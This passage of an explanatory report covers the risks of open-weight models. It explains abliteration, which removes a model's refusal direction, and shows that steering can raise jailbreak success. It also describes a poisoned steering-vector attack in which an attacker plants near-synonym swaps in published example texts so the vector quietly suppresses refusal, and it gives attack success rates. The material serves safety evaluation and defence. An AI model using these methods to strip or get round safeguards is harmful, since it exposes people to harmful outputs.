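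It is less clear whether serious harm has followed. Blanco summarises an argument by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the case for banning open models is weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but the period is short. Attacks with a private copy also leave no records with the developer, so investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

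Open weights also have large benefits. Outside researchers can study and adapt the models, and control over AI is less concentrated in a few companies. Most of the experiments on activation edits discussed so far required access to a model's internals. Fasano and colleagues warn about GLM-5.3 but acknowledge that its skills can help people secure their own systems. Andrew Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about such models.

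Much of the disagreement is about what a new release should be compared with. OpenAI gave weight to its judgment that gpt-oss added little to what existing open models could already do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* warns that a long series of releases could each meet that standard and still add up to a dangerous level of risk. Developers should therefore report both the added risk and the absolute level. Removing refusal from a weak model probably adds little to what a search engine offers, but the same edit matters far more in a model that can write working exploits.

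### Hosted models and borrowed steering vectors

A company that steers a hosted model faces fewer kinds of attack, because its users can't change the weights. But in earlier experiments, even steering for innocent purposes often made jailbreak prompts more successful, so a refusal test on the unsteered model is not enough. The company's safety claim should cover the exact vector, layer and strength in use, and it should run a new test that includes jailbreak prompts whenever any of them changes.

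Using someone else's steering vector is another risk. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* considers an attacker who publishes example texts for a harmless style, such as writing in lower case, together with the vector computed from them. The attacker has replaced 4% to 6% of the tokens in those texts, mostly with near-synonyms, so that the vector also pushes the model away from refusal.

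The test covered four styles on each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. With poisoned vectors, the models gave harmful answers to 20% to 55% of plain harmful requests. With clean vectors at the same strength, the rate stayed below 11% in seven of the eight cases. In six of the eight, the poisoned vector also produced the advertised style about as reliably as the clean one, to within 7 points.

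A careful user could recompute the vector from the published texts, find that it matches, and still be deceived, because the texts themselves are poisoned. Trying the vector on harmless prompts wouldn't reveal the poisoning either. Testing it on ordinary harmful requests probably would, because the damage appeared on those requests.

Removing the refusal direction from the poisoned vectors closed about 82% of the gap in attack success between poisoned and clean vectors. The same repair did much less for the ordinary steering vectors that Li and Kasneci tested. This attack works by turning the vector towards the direction that the repair removes, which would explain the difference. An attacker who expected the repair could try to exploit a different direction, so the repair may not remain as effective.

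### Rewriting an overbroad claim

Suppose a developer released the 8-billion-parameter Llama with SEAM and described it like this:

> This model is safe to release with open weights because its refusals are tamper-resistant.

The measurements by Kuo and colleagues support a very different statement:

Without an attack, this model gave harmful answers to at most 2% of requests in each of three benchmarks. Its refusals are not robust to abliteration. When a request counted as answered if any of 96 edits worked, the model gave harmful answers to 73% of BeaverTails requests, 93% of HarmBench requests and 96% of AdvBench requests. With a single edit chosen in advance, the rates were 58%, 8% and 84%, respectively. Adding a generic prefilled opening to abliteration did not raise the rates, but other openings, jailbreak prompts or steering might. These figures do not cover harmful fine-tuning, the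 attack that SEAM is meant to stop. The harmful answers indicate that the model still has harmful knowledge.

The developer might still have good reason to release the model, for example if its knowledge is too limited to help anyone do serious harm. To show that, the developer would need to test the model's capabilities with refusal removed, and none of the figures above comes from such a test.
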